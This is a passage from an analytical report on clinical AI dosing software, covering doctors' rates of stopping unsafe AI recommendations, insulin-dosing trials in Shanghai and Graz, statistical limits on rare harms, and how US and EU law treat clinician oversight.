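Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is unsafe and doctors keep the same stop rates. Of 10,000 recommendations, 100 are unsafe and doctors stop 83 of them. The other 9,900 are safe and doctors stop 2,871. Only 83 of the 2,954 stopped recommendations, about 3%, are then unsafe. For any share p of unsafe advice, the calculation is:

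unsafe share of stopped advice = 0.83p / [0.83p + 0.29(1 − p)]

| Unsafe recommendations | Share of stopped recommendations that are unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 (the experiment) | 59% |
| 1 in 10 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

The doctors would still protect patients. Of the 7,046 recommendations they let through, 17 (about 0.24%) would be unsafe, compared with 1% if nobody checked. But they would stop nearly 30% of all recommendations, including about 35 safe ones for every unsafe one. A manager who saw these figures might press doctors to stop fewer recommendations. Unless the doctors could tell which stops were unnecessary, they would then also let through more unsafe advice.

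### Does it harm patients to stop safe advice?

In this experiment, a dose counted as safe if it was not extreme. Nobody knows the best dose for patients like these, and the doctors disagreed about it before they saw any advice. Among the 19 doctors with eye recordings, a doctor's first fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 mL an hour. A doctor who stops a safe recommendation usually replaces one plausible dose with another, and because the patient was a mannequin, there is no way to tell which would have been better.

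Some doctors may also have disagreed with the researchers about which doses were safe. When Nagendran and colleagues tested the cases on other doctors at Imperial, those doctors agreed with the labels 93% of the time. Agreement was high, but a doctor could still have had a defensible reason to stop a "safe" dose or accept an "unsafe" one.

Whether these refusals would lead to deaths depends on how good the software is. If many doses work about equally well, as the study by Park and colleagues suggested, refusing safe advice does little harm, but the software also does little good. If the software chooses better doses than doctors do, patients lose some of the benefit when doctors refuse its advice. They could lose more than 29% of it, because doctors may be most likely to refuse the unusual advice that any improvement depends on.

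Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". A doctor has to tell whether unusual advice would help or harm the patient, perhaps without knowing the reason for the advice. Nagendran and colleagues consider too much reluctance to use such advice less dangerous than too much trust, at least from a medico-legal standpoint, because a patient whose doctor rejects the advice still gets the current standard of care. This is a good argument while the software has no proven benefit. If a trial showed that it saved lives, standard care would become the more dangerous choice for some patients.

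### How many unsafe doses would remain?

The stop rate can also fill the gap in the AI Clinician's safety analysis, which gave the software barrier as 0.881 and the clinician barrier as unknown. Take 1,000 hazardous situations, in each of which the software would recommend an unsafe dose if it had no safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 88.1% of these recommendations, 119 remain. If doctors then stop 83% of those, about 20 situations still end in an unsafe dose:

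1,000 × (1 − 0.881) × (1 − 0.83) ≈ 20

The confidence interval for the stop rate alone gives a range of 11 to 30. The least secure of the calculation's several assumptions is that 0.881 is the probability that the software prevents an unsafe recommendation. Judging by the counts in the 2022 analysis by Festor and colleagues, 0.881 is almost certainly the ratio of the software's unsafe recommendations to the doctors' unsafe decisions in the records. If so, the software would make 881 unsafe recommendations for every 1,000 unsafe decisions by doctors, and doctors who stopped 83% of those recommendations would let through about 150.

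The calculation also assumes that doctors would stop the same share of the unsafe recommendations that get past the software's safeguards as they did in the experiment. These may be harder to recognize as unsafe, for instance because the record is missing information that the doctor doesn't have either. If doctors stopped only half of the 119, about 60 would get through. The two studies also defined unsafe doses differently. The software study used four general rules, while the experiment with doctors used doses written for six particular patients.

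Finally, the calculation counts every stopped recommendation as a protected patient, although the doctor might replace it with another unsafe dose. It could also underestimate protection, because doctors using advisory software have to order each dose themselves, and some who would have let an unsafe dose run automatically might never have prescribed it.

### Stop rates on a real ward

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unsafe doses may have made the stop rate too high. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to find a lower bound on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. More plausible errors can mislead clinicians, as they did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. This can happen even when errors are common. In the mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, close to the share of unsafe advice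 on the mock ward, and the wrong ones misled even very experienced radiologists.

Unsafe advice would also be much rarer on a real ward, and people often miss what they seldom see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms read in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. In a laboratory search task by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared 10% of the time and 30% when they appeared 1% of the time.

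If rarity had the same effect on dosing, the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors failed to stop would rise by a factor of 2.5, from 17% to about 43%, and the 20 unsafe doses in the calculation would become about 50. The effect may well be weaker, because a recommended dose is easy to see, while a small tumour can be hard to find in an image.

The doctors on the mock ward had no time limit and no other patients waiting. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology study, experts assessed half of the images under a time limit. Under time pressure, they did not abandon correct judgements for wrong AI advice more often, but they relied on the advice more and made larger errors when it misled them. A similar effect in intensive care could leave the stop rate unchanged while doctors moved further towards a bad dose.

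What doctors know about the software may also affect how they respond to its advice. The researchers told them that it had done well on past records but nobody had tested it prospectively, on patients during their treatment. According to the study's registration, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the researchers planned to describe a hypothetical tool with no prospective evidence of safety, so that unsafe suggestions would be possible. A hospital would probably introduce approved software with more reassurance. Doctors there also would not be asked after every recommendation whether they wanted to stop it, a question that invites suspicion.

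Doctors could stop more unsafe advice in real care than they did on the mock ward. Intensive care doctors usually set a target for blood pressure or urine output and let the nurse adjust the dose, so the nurse could notice if a dose overshot the target. Doctors can also watch a real patient's response and correct a mistake within minutes. On the mock ward, they made one decision for each patient and never saw its result.

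Seeing patients' outcomes does not always help physicians notice an AI system's errors, though. In the first of two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians decided whether to give a fictitious drug to each of 60 invented patients. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were wrong, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians saw immediately whether each patient had recovered, yet Vinas and colleagues found that they generally trusted the labels and struggled to learn from the results. In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice.

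The physicians in those experiments knew only each patient's label, so they had less information than a doctor at the bedside. A doctor would notice a sudden fall in blood pressure after a bad vasopressor recommendation far more easily than a difference in recovery rates. But if the software recommended slightly too much fluid for every patient of a certain kind, doctors could detect the harm only by comparing many patients, and the physicians in the experiments failed at a similar comparison.

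## Insulin dosing in Shanghai hospitals: from chart review to randomized trial

Learned dosing software has come closest to a good trial in insulin treatment for type 2 diabetes. Insulin is a favourable case because nurses measure glucose several times a day and a bad dose shows up within hours. Researchers at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai and their colleagues built two systems. One uses reinforcement learning, and its only trial had 16 patients and no control group. The other, which imitates senior doctors, was tested in a randomized trial of 149 patients. Because the two teams overlap, readers can easily credit the first system with the second one's results.

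### How the 2023 system chooses a dose

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, built and tested the first system on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They divided each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime. The system combines a patient model, which predicts the next glucose reading from a patient's history and a proposed insulin dose, with a policy that proposes the doses.

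In training, the policy proposes a dose, the patient model predicts the result, and the policy proposes the next dose based on that prediction. This lets the software try doses that no doctor gave, without risk to patients. Seven such steps make a one-day plan. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, so a reading a day later counts about half as much as the next reading.

Each predicted glucose reading receives a reward between −1 and 1. The formula as printed would score every reading above 70 mg/dL at −1, evidently because of a misplaced bracket. In its usual form, the reward is 1 at about 112 mg/dL, falls to 0 at 180 and reaches −1 at about 219. Any reading below 70 also scores −1, so a glucose of 65, which a glass of juice would correct, scores the same as a glucose of 35, which can cause a seizure.

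The patient model's glucose predictions were also inaccurate, with an average error of 38 mg/dL on one set of test records and 41 mg/dL on another. With an error of 38, the model could predict a healthy 100 mg/dL for a patient whose glucose is actually 62, which is too low. If the model underestimates how far a large dose lowers glucose, a policy trained only on the model will favour that dose.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second training signal, which penalises the policy for departing from the dose that the doctor gave. Training minimizes a sum:

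total = loss on recorded treatment + loss on simulated treatment + difference from the doctors' doses

The first two terms fall as the reward rises, and the third is ordinary imitation of doctors' doses. As a much simplified example, suppose the patient model predicts the best result at 16 units, but doctors gave similar patients 10. A policy that minimizes (d − 16)² + (d − 10)², where d is the dose, chooses 13. The imitation term halves the overdose if 10 was right, but leaves the patient three units short if 16 was right.

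The signal thus protects patients from unusual doses that look good only because the patient model is inaccurate. It also partly makes up for the reward not accounting for how low glucose falls, since doctors try hard to avoid severe lows. But if doctors habitually raise insulin too slowly, the signal pushes the software towards the same slow increases it was meant to improve on. Wang and colleagues object to pure imitation because expert practice is not always the best. Like the penalties added to the AI Clinician's reward, the signal discourages extreme doses without ruling them out, and the policy can choose any dose from 1 to 40 units.

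### Dose errors on paper

On the test records, the software's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units, and by 1.20 units on the second set. This difference measures how closely the software matched past practice, so a dose better than the doctor's would count as an error. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the result as better dose optimization than other methods achieved.

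For a fairer test, 15 doctors, five at each of three levels of experience, chose doses for 40 past patients. Three specialists with at least 15 years' experience reviewed all the plans without knowing who or what had produced them, and supplied their own doses as the reference.

| | Average difference from the specialists' dose (units) |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors (1–3 years) | 1.46 |
| Intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 |
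| Software | 1.18 |
| Senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 |

These differences are small for patients who may need 30 units a day. But an average can hide a few large errors, which matter most for safety. The software adjusted the dose in the same direction as the specialists and came within 20% of their dose in 184 of 226 cases (81.4%). The paper does not report how far off the worst of the other 42 were.

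The specialists also compared the software's plans with those that treating doctors had used at another hospital. They preferred the software's plan 64% of the time, and 66% when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. These results are encouraging, but they reflect only expert opinion, because no patient in either comparison received the software's doses.

### Twenty patients at the bedside, then sixteen

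In the next test, on the ward, three endocrinologists (specialists in hormone disorders, including diabetes) reviewed 40 plans for 20 patients, who could receive the plans the doctors adopted. Wang and colleagues reported an acceptance rate of about 70% at the first review. When the doctors repeated the review after at least two weeks of working with the software, they adopted 77.5% of the plans.

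The 70% is the share of plans that doctors considered acceptable, and the 77.5% is the share they chose to use. The paper calls first-round adoption "relatively low" and reports that it then rose by 31.25% to that level. First-round adoption was therefore about 46% if the rise is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative. Neither works out to a whole number of plans out of 40, so the true figure is unclear. It was evidently below 70%, which means doctors preferred their own plans to some they had found acceptable.

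Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. Trust may well have grown, but they did not check whether the additional plans that doctors adopted deserved it.

In the 16-patient trial, doctors confirmed doses twice a day for up to five days and could reject any of them, but they adopted 90.2%. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 mg/dL in the last 24, and time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Patients spent about 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL at both the start and the end, and none had severe hypoglycemia (dangerously low glucose).

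Without a control group, these results don't show what the software contributed. The patients were admitted with poorly controlled diabetes and received standard meals, regular insulin and seven glucose tests a day, so their glucose would probably have fallen under any competent doctor. To calculate the sample size, the researchers assumed that clinicians adjusting insulin would lower average glucose by 45 mg/dL, the same fall they observed with the software.

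### The randomized trial tested different software

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, ran a randomized trial with the control group that the earlier work lacked, but they tested the other system. That system originated in software described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, which was trained on the records of 3,275 patients. The randomized trial's *Study protocol* says the system was built to "mimic" senior doctors' dosing. It uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

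This is in effect behavioural cloning, because the software is trained without a reward based on whether a dose worked. The trial was not a follow-up to the reinforcement learning study, since it began recruiting in October 2021, eight months before the 16-patient trial began.

Three Shanghai hospitals took part. After one day of insulin treatment under their doctors, 75 patients were assigned to the software and 74 to senior doctors with more than ten years' experience. Each day for five days, the software calculated doses for the next 24 hours, and doctors reviewed and confirmed them on their morning rounds. Patients in both groups wore a glucose sensor, but neither they nor their doctors could use its readings to adjust treatment.

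Time in range was 76.4% in the software group and 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). This was a noninferiority trial, designed to show that the software was not worse than the doctors by more than a chosen margin, in this case 6 points, or about 86 minutes a day. The lower end of the interval corresponds to about 39 minutes a day less in range, so the software met the noninferiority criterion. It would not have done so with a margin of 2 points. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the software was better.

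Patients in both groups spent similar amounts of time with low glucose. The software group received less insulin, a median of 27.2 units a day compared with 30.2, mostly because its doses were lower at the start.

Matching senior doctors is a good result for software designed to imitate them, and such software could be useful on a ward without senior doctors. The result provides little evidence about whether reinforcement learning can improve on their dosing. It also provides little evidence about how well the software would do unsupervised, because a doctor confirmed the doses for every patient in the software group. Two independent chief physicians were to review the software's regimen whenever a patient's glucose fell below 54 or rose above 360, and to withdraw the patient if they disagreed with the regimen. No patient seems to have left the trial for that reason.

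### 752 of 760 recommendations

Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations (98.9%). The article does not report whether doctors raised or lowered the dose in the other eight cases, why they did so, or how the patients fared. The protocol required staff to record any difference between the recommended dose and the dose given, so the information should exist.

Such a high acceptance rate would be expected if the advice was sound. On test records, the doses calculated by Chen and colleagues' software differed from the recorded doses by 6.9% on average. A doctor who would have given 15 units would typically see a recommendation of 14 or 16 and have little reason to change it. In that study's own trial, which had 23 patients and no control group, doctors accepted 97.8% of the recommended doses.

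But routine approval by doctors would also explain the rate. The software had already calculated the dose, doctors were on a busy morning round, and each patient had about ten recommendations over the five days. After a few dozen reasonable doses, a doctor might stop checking each one against the chart. The ten doctors who completed a questionnaire gave the software 4.2 out of 5 for saving time, but they could have saved it by calculating less or by checking less.

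We can't tell from the eight rejections how many unsafe doses reached patients. Suppose all eight rejected doses were unsafe. If doctors caught unsafe doses at the 83% rate measured on the mock ward, there were about ten in total and two reached patients. If they caught only one in ten, there were 80 and 72 reached patients. The second case is implausible if "unsafe" means a massive overdose, since no patient had severe hypoglycemia, but more plausible if the doses were moderately wrong or too low.

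Several kinds of data would help to tell careful review from routine approval:

- **The doctor's own dose, recorded before the recommendation appears.** As in the sepsis workflow designed by Jia and colleagues, this would show whether doctors already agreed with the software or changed their doses to match it.
- **The size, direction and reason for each override, with the glucose readings that followed.** Eight cases would fit in a short table.
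- **What doctors looked at before accepting.** The hospital's computer could log whether they opened the glucose chart and how long they spent on it.
- **Their response to advice that is known to be wrong.** Researchers can test this safely with past cases.

Zhongshan Hospital has run a study of the last kind. MedPath's *Explainable Insulin Decision-making System to Assist Physicians in Diabetes Management*, a copy of the study's registration, describes junior and senior doctors choosing insulin doses without AI, with a recommended dose, with an explained dose, and with a deliberately faulty explained dose. The researchers planned to compare the doctors' doses with experts' doses and to ask the doctors how confident they were. The entry lists the study as completed but gives no results. If the doctors rejected most of the faulty doses, that would suggest the 98.9% reflects judgement much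 more than habit.

### No severe hypoglycemia in 75 patients

Ying and colleagues defined severe hypoglycemia as a glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode requiring another person's help. No patient in either group had it, but with so few patients, a real danger could easily go undetected. If each patient has a probability p of severe hypoglycemia during the five days, the chance that none of 75 has it is (1 − p)⁷⁵.

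| True rate | Chance of seeing no case among 75 patients |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 69% |
| 1% | 47% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 4% | 5% |

The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁷⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/75) ≈ 0.039

The trial is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, or one patient in 25. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of patients, gives nearly the same limit. By that rule, researchers would need about 300 patients on the software with no cases to bring the limit down to 1%, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

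These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the true rate were 0.9%, as in the software group of the large intensive care trial by Dubois and colleagues, there would still be about a 50% chance of seeing no cases among 75 patients. The senior doctors' group had no cases either, so this trial can't show which approach is safer in this respect.

Ying and colleagues counted low-glucose events from finger-prick readings, which staff took before meals and at bedtime. The count would have missed a patient whose glucose fell below 40 at three in the morning and recovered without symptoms. Many such episodes are unlikely, though, because the sensors recorded overnight and showed little time below 54 in either group.

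### Who was excluded

The 4% limit applies only to patients like those in the trial. Ying and colleagues screened 305 people and enrolled 149, all admitted to specialist diabetes wards to bring their glucose under control. The trial excluded:

- patients with acute complications of diabetes, such as ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood);
- patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease;
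- patients with severe infections, severe swelling or poor circulation in the limbs;
- patients due to have surgery during their stay;
- patients with psychiatric or psychological illness, and anyone unable to follow the protocol;
- pregnant or breastfeeding women;
- patients with a body mass index of 45 or more.

Many of these patients are the ones doctors are most likely to give the wrong insulin dose. Failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so an ordinary dose can last too long. Infection raises glucose, and insulin needs fall again as the patient recovers. Surgical patients go hours without food. Ying and colleagues also acknowledge that the trial did not cover patients on corticosteroids or tube feeding. Software that imitates doctors' usual doses for stable patients might do worse with all of these groups, and a doctor used to accepting 99% of its recommendations might be slow to notice.

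A second randomized trial is meant to test AI-assisted dosing on general wards, where patients have other illnesses. MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* lists it as recruiting, with 140 patients planned. It too excludes patients who have severe kidney disease or infection or who take more than low doses of steroids, as well as anyone with a history of severe or repeated hypoglycemia. If none of the roughly 70 patients on the software had a particular harm, the upper limit on the rate of that harm would again be about 4%.

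### Doctors and nurses also accept simple rules

Two 2026 studies from Graz, Austria, tested GlucoTab, older software whose developers wrote its dosing rules by hand. The results suggest that its acceptance rate is not noticeably lower than that of machine-learning software, so a high rate may not reflect what machine learning added.

*Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026) followed 30 hospital patients. A doctor confirmed the total daily dose once a day, and nurses received a recommendation after each glucose test. *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management* (Lichtenegger, Scholle-Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studied nine older people whom nurses visited at home.

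| Study | How the software sets doses | Who decided | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 16 patients | Reinforcement learning plus imitation | Doctors | 90.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 23 patients | Imitation | Doctors | 97.8% |
| Ying and colleagues, 75 patients | Imitation | Doctors | 98.9% |
| Aberer and colleagues, 30 patients | Written rules | Doctors | 94.2% of total daily doses |
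| | | Nurses | 99.5% of long-acting doses, 85% of rapid-acting doses |
| Lichtenegger and colleagues, 9 patients | Written rules | Nurses | 95.8% of adjustments to long-acting doses |

Doctors accepted recommendations least often from the only system designed to improve on their own dosing. This may be because its doses differed from theirs more often, but 16 patients are too few to tell, and the studies counted recommendations differently.

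The lower figure for rapid-acting insulin is more informative. In Graz, nurses gave most of these doses before meals, when they could see whether the patient was well enough to eat. A doctor who approves the day's insulin in the morning doesn't yet know whether the patient will eat lunch. The rate may be lower, at 85%, because nurses used information that the software lacked, although Aberer and colleagues do not give the nurses' reasons.

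Aberer and colleagues report how staff changed the recommended doses, which the Shanghai article does not. Staff corrected 67 rapid-acting doses, usually downwards, by a median of two units. They changed only five long-acting doses, four of them on the patient's first day. These overrides were small and cautious, like most of those Amrein and colleagues counted in intensive care. No finger-prick reading fell below 40, but with only 30 patients, the true proportion who would have such a reading could still be as high as about 10%. As with the intensive care overrides, nobody knows whether the lower doses protected patients or left their glucose too high.

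In the home care study, doctors declined the software's help and chose the first dose themselves in eight of nine cases. All nine patients were already on insulin, so the doctors had a dose to start from. Nurses then followed 295 of 308 recommended adjustments. Counting only the nurses' responses would leave out the first dose, where clinicians relied most on their own judgement. GlucoTab automatically logs every recommendation and the nurse's response, so a hospital could collect this kind of detail with little effort.

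### Seven randomized trials, one with doctors in charge

*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review published in October by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), found seven randomized trials of such systems. The trial by Ying and colleagues was the largest and the only one the reviewers judged to be at low risk of bias. The others had 6 to 50 participants. Five of the seven trials concerned type 1 diabetes, and according to the review's descriptions, none of the systems used reinforcement learning.

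The Shanghai trial was also the only one in which hospital doctors decided whether to accept each dose. In three of the others, software controlled an insulin pump. In the remaining three, people with diabetes received the advice themselves and followed it less than the Shanghai doctors did. In one British trial, participants accepted 78.7% of mealtime doses from a calculator that adapted to them, compared with 93.5% from an ordinary calculator, and they lowered the adaptive doses more. Glucose control was no better with the adaptive version.

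Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that low acceptance limited the benefit. That is possible, but participants may also have been right to distrust some of the doses, since those who lowered them knew what they were about to eat and how they had reacted to insulin before.

The review reports no severe hypoglycemia attributable to the software in any of the seven trials, which enrolled 321 people in total. Many of them were in comparison groups, and even if all 321 had used the software, the absence of cases would rule out only a rate above about 1%. Four of the trials tested each system for a week or less, and the shortest test lasted 20 hours in a hotel.

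## What US and European law asks of the clinician's review

In the Shanghai insulin trial, doctors confirmed doses on their morning rounds. That step also matters legally. US law exempts some software from medical device regulation partly because a clinician can review its advice. European law regulates dosing software whether or not a clinician reviews it, and will require makers to design it so that people can oversee it. Neither sets a minimum share of unsafe doses that clinicians must catch.

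### The American exemption

Software that recommends treatment for a disease normally counts as a medical device in the United States, but a 2016 law exempts some of it. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued on 29 January to replace a version about three weeks old. The guidance is not binding, but it tells developers when the agency is likely to act. Software is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

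1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

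Software that meets all four conditions can still lose the exemption if it is in the highest-risk device class, or if the government formally finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

The fourth condition concerns the software's purpose. Developers must give clinicians the means to review the advice, and FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their design does this. But they do not have to show that clinicians review the advice, or that clinicians who review it reject unsafe doses.

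### Single doses, urgent decisions and opaque models

FDA takes the third condition to mean that software should offer options rather than one specific treatment. In January, it said it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has not changed its reading of the law or explained how developers should judge whether a single option is appropriate.

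Dosing software fits this allowance badly. In sepsis, several doses may be reasonable and nobody knows which is best, so a developer would struggle to argue that only one is appropriate. Listing several doses would satisfy the third condition more easily, but it may not help patients. In the 2026 sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, a list of options did not improve physicians' choices.

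Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice. This is still true after the January revision, which, as the National Law Review noted, removed time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third condition. The FDA adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, citing one aeronautics conference paper from 2004. The claim is plausible, but evidence from medicine would be more convincing, and the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* only partly supports it.

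The agency does not rule out machine learning or secret algorithms. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected inputs.

For the AI Clinician, such a description would cover the 750 states, the Boston records and the lack of a clinical trial. That would help a doctor decide how far to trust the system in general, but it would help much less in deciding whether 0.30 µg/kg/min is wrong for a particular patient. FDA says that clinicians also benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for instance which guideline criteria the patient met. A learned policy has no such criteria, only an estimated value for each dose, which a doctor cannot independently check.

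### How Europe classifies dosing software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A wrong dose of vasopressor or insulin can kill, which suggests class III, though a manufacturer might argue for IIb where staff would have time to correct a mistake. The European Commission proposed changes to the classification rules in December 2025.

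Under EU medical device law, an independent body must assess devices in class IIa or higher before they are sold. That requirement also makes AI software "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, only a narrow group of devices that makers can certify themselves may fall outside this category. A doctor's review does not exempt dosing software from either law.

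The AI Act's *Article 14* (European Commission) requires makers to provide high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

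Awareness is a modest requirement, since wrong suggestions misled physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues even after a course on evaluating AI output. The power to override also helps little when a nurse has no reason to suspect the dose. Still, Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask a maker for evidence that they can.

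These duties do not apply yet. A regulation published by the Council of the EU (2026) postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems already on the market by the 2028 date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Makers therefore have some reason to sell their software before the 2028 deadline and change it as little as possible afterwards.

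The device industry wanted a single set of rules under the Medical Device Regulation but did not get it (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026). But the Commission can limit individual AI Act requirements, including those on oversight, where device law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text.

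### Three designs under both laws

| Design | United States | European Union | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommends a vasopressor dose every hour | Almost certainly a device | Probably class III, and high-risk | Judges a new dose each hour, often under pressure |
| Software recommends a daily insulin dose, which a doctor confirms on rounds | Uncertain | Class IIb or III, and high-risk | Reviews a day's doses in a few minutes |
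| A pump measures glucose and sets the insulin dose itself | A device | Class III, and high-risk | Watches for problems and stops the pump |

The hourly vasopressor system fails the FDA's fourth condition because the decision is urgent. If it reads blood pressure continuously from a monitor, it also fails the first. The automatic pump analyses a continuous pattern of glucose readings and does not give anyone a recommendation to review. In Europe, a separate rule puts such closed-loop devices in class III.

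The daily insulin dose is the hardest case in the United States. FDA treats a single glucose result as medical information and readings from a continuous sensor as a pattern, but accepts that there is a continuum between the two. The Shanghai software used finger-prick readings, so it might meet the first condition, but the same software connected to a continuous sensor would not. FDA's list of exempt software includes a program that analyzes a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. An insulin program looks similar, but it recommends one dose, and its mistakes can do harm within hours.

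If the insulin program qualified, the developer could sell it without the FDA checking it first. But with this design, the Shanghai doctors accepted nearly every recommendation, perhaps partly out of routine.

### Overrides and incidents after release

High-risk systems in Europe will have to record events automatically, and hospitals will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logging rule does not specifically mention overrides, but the law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse them, and to use patterns of disagreement when they update a model. Six months of logs from one hospital would probably cover too few patients to detect even a doubling of a rare harm such as severe low glucose.

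Hospitals will also have to report serious incidents, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include those in which a system leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm, so an incident may still count even if a doctor confirmed the dose. Makers of medical devices, though, report injuries mainly under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

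American hospitals must notify both the FDA and the manufacturer when a device may have caused a death, and the manufacturer when it may have caused a serious injury. These requirements do not apply to software that is exempt from the device rules. Hospitals also do not have to report a dangerous recommendation that a nurse stops in time, although such a recommendation is some of the best evidence that the software needs fixing.

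### When a maker retrains the model

US and European law both let a maker plan changes in advance. In the United States, the FDA can authorise a plan that describes the intended changes and how the maker will test them. Updates within the plan then need no new application. In Europe, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. A hospital that makes such a change, perhaps by retraining purchased software on its own patients' data, takes on the maker's legal duties.

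Retraining carries a particular danger once doctors have started to follow the software's advice, because the new records partly reflect the old model's mistakes. Suppose a timing error in the original training data leads the software to recommend 10 units of insulin for 1,000 patients who look identical in the records, when 8 units would be safer for all of them. One hundred of the patients are frail, but nobody has recorded this. At 10 units, 30% of the frail patients and 2% of the others have low glucose, compared with 10% and 1% at 8 units.

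Doctors notice that 50 of the frail patients look unwell and lower their dose to 8. They accept the recommendation for everyone else.

| Dose given | Patients | Low glucose in the new records | Low glucose if all 1,000 had received this dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units | 50 | 5 (10%) | 19 (1.9%) |
| 10 units | 950 | 33 (3.5%) | 48 (4.8%) |

The maker now corrects the timing error and retrains the software on the new records. The safer dose appears to carry nearly three times the risk of the more dangerous one, so the software keeps recommending 10 units. Each of the doctors' 50 good decisions counts as evidence against the lower dose. This is ordinary confounding, but the software has made it worse, because before its release some doctors would have given 8 units out of habit to patients who were not frail, and those patients would have provided a fairer comparison.

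If doctors accept nearly every dose recommended by software that imitates them, the difference between the software's doses and the recorded ones shrinks almost to zero, whether or not the doses are good. The maker could mistake this for an improvement in accuracy.

The AI Act requires makers to examine training data for biases that could affect health, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Makers must also reduce the risk of feedback loops in systems that "continue to learn" after release. It is less clear whether this second duty covers a model that a maker retrains once a year and releases as a new version.

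Makers can limit the problem by recording the software version, the recommended dose, the doctor's own first choice and the final dose. They can also keep a comparison group of patients whose doctors do not see the advice, because without one, more records may only make the maker more confident in the wrong dose.

### Staged oversight

Regulators can also start with close review and relax it as evidence accumulates. For example, a regulator could let an AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they were issued for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

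By the rule of three, finding no serious errors in 100 patients is still compatible with a serious error rate of up to 3%, and finding none in 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Those limits may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm and can be stopped by the patient, but a 3% rate would be alarming for insulin.

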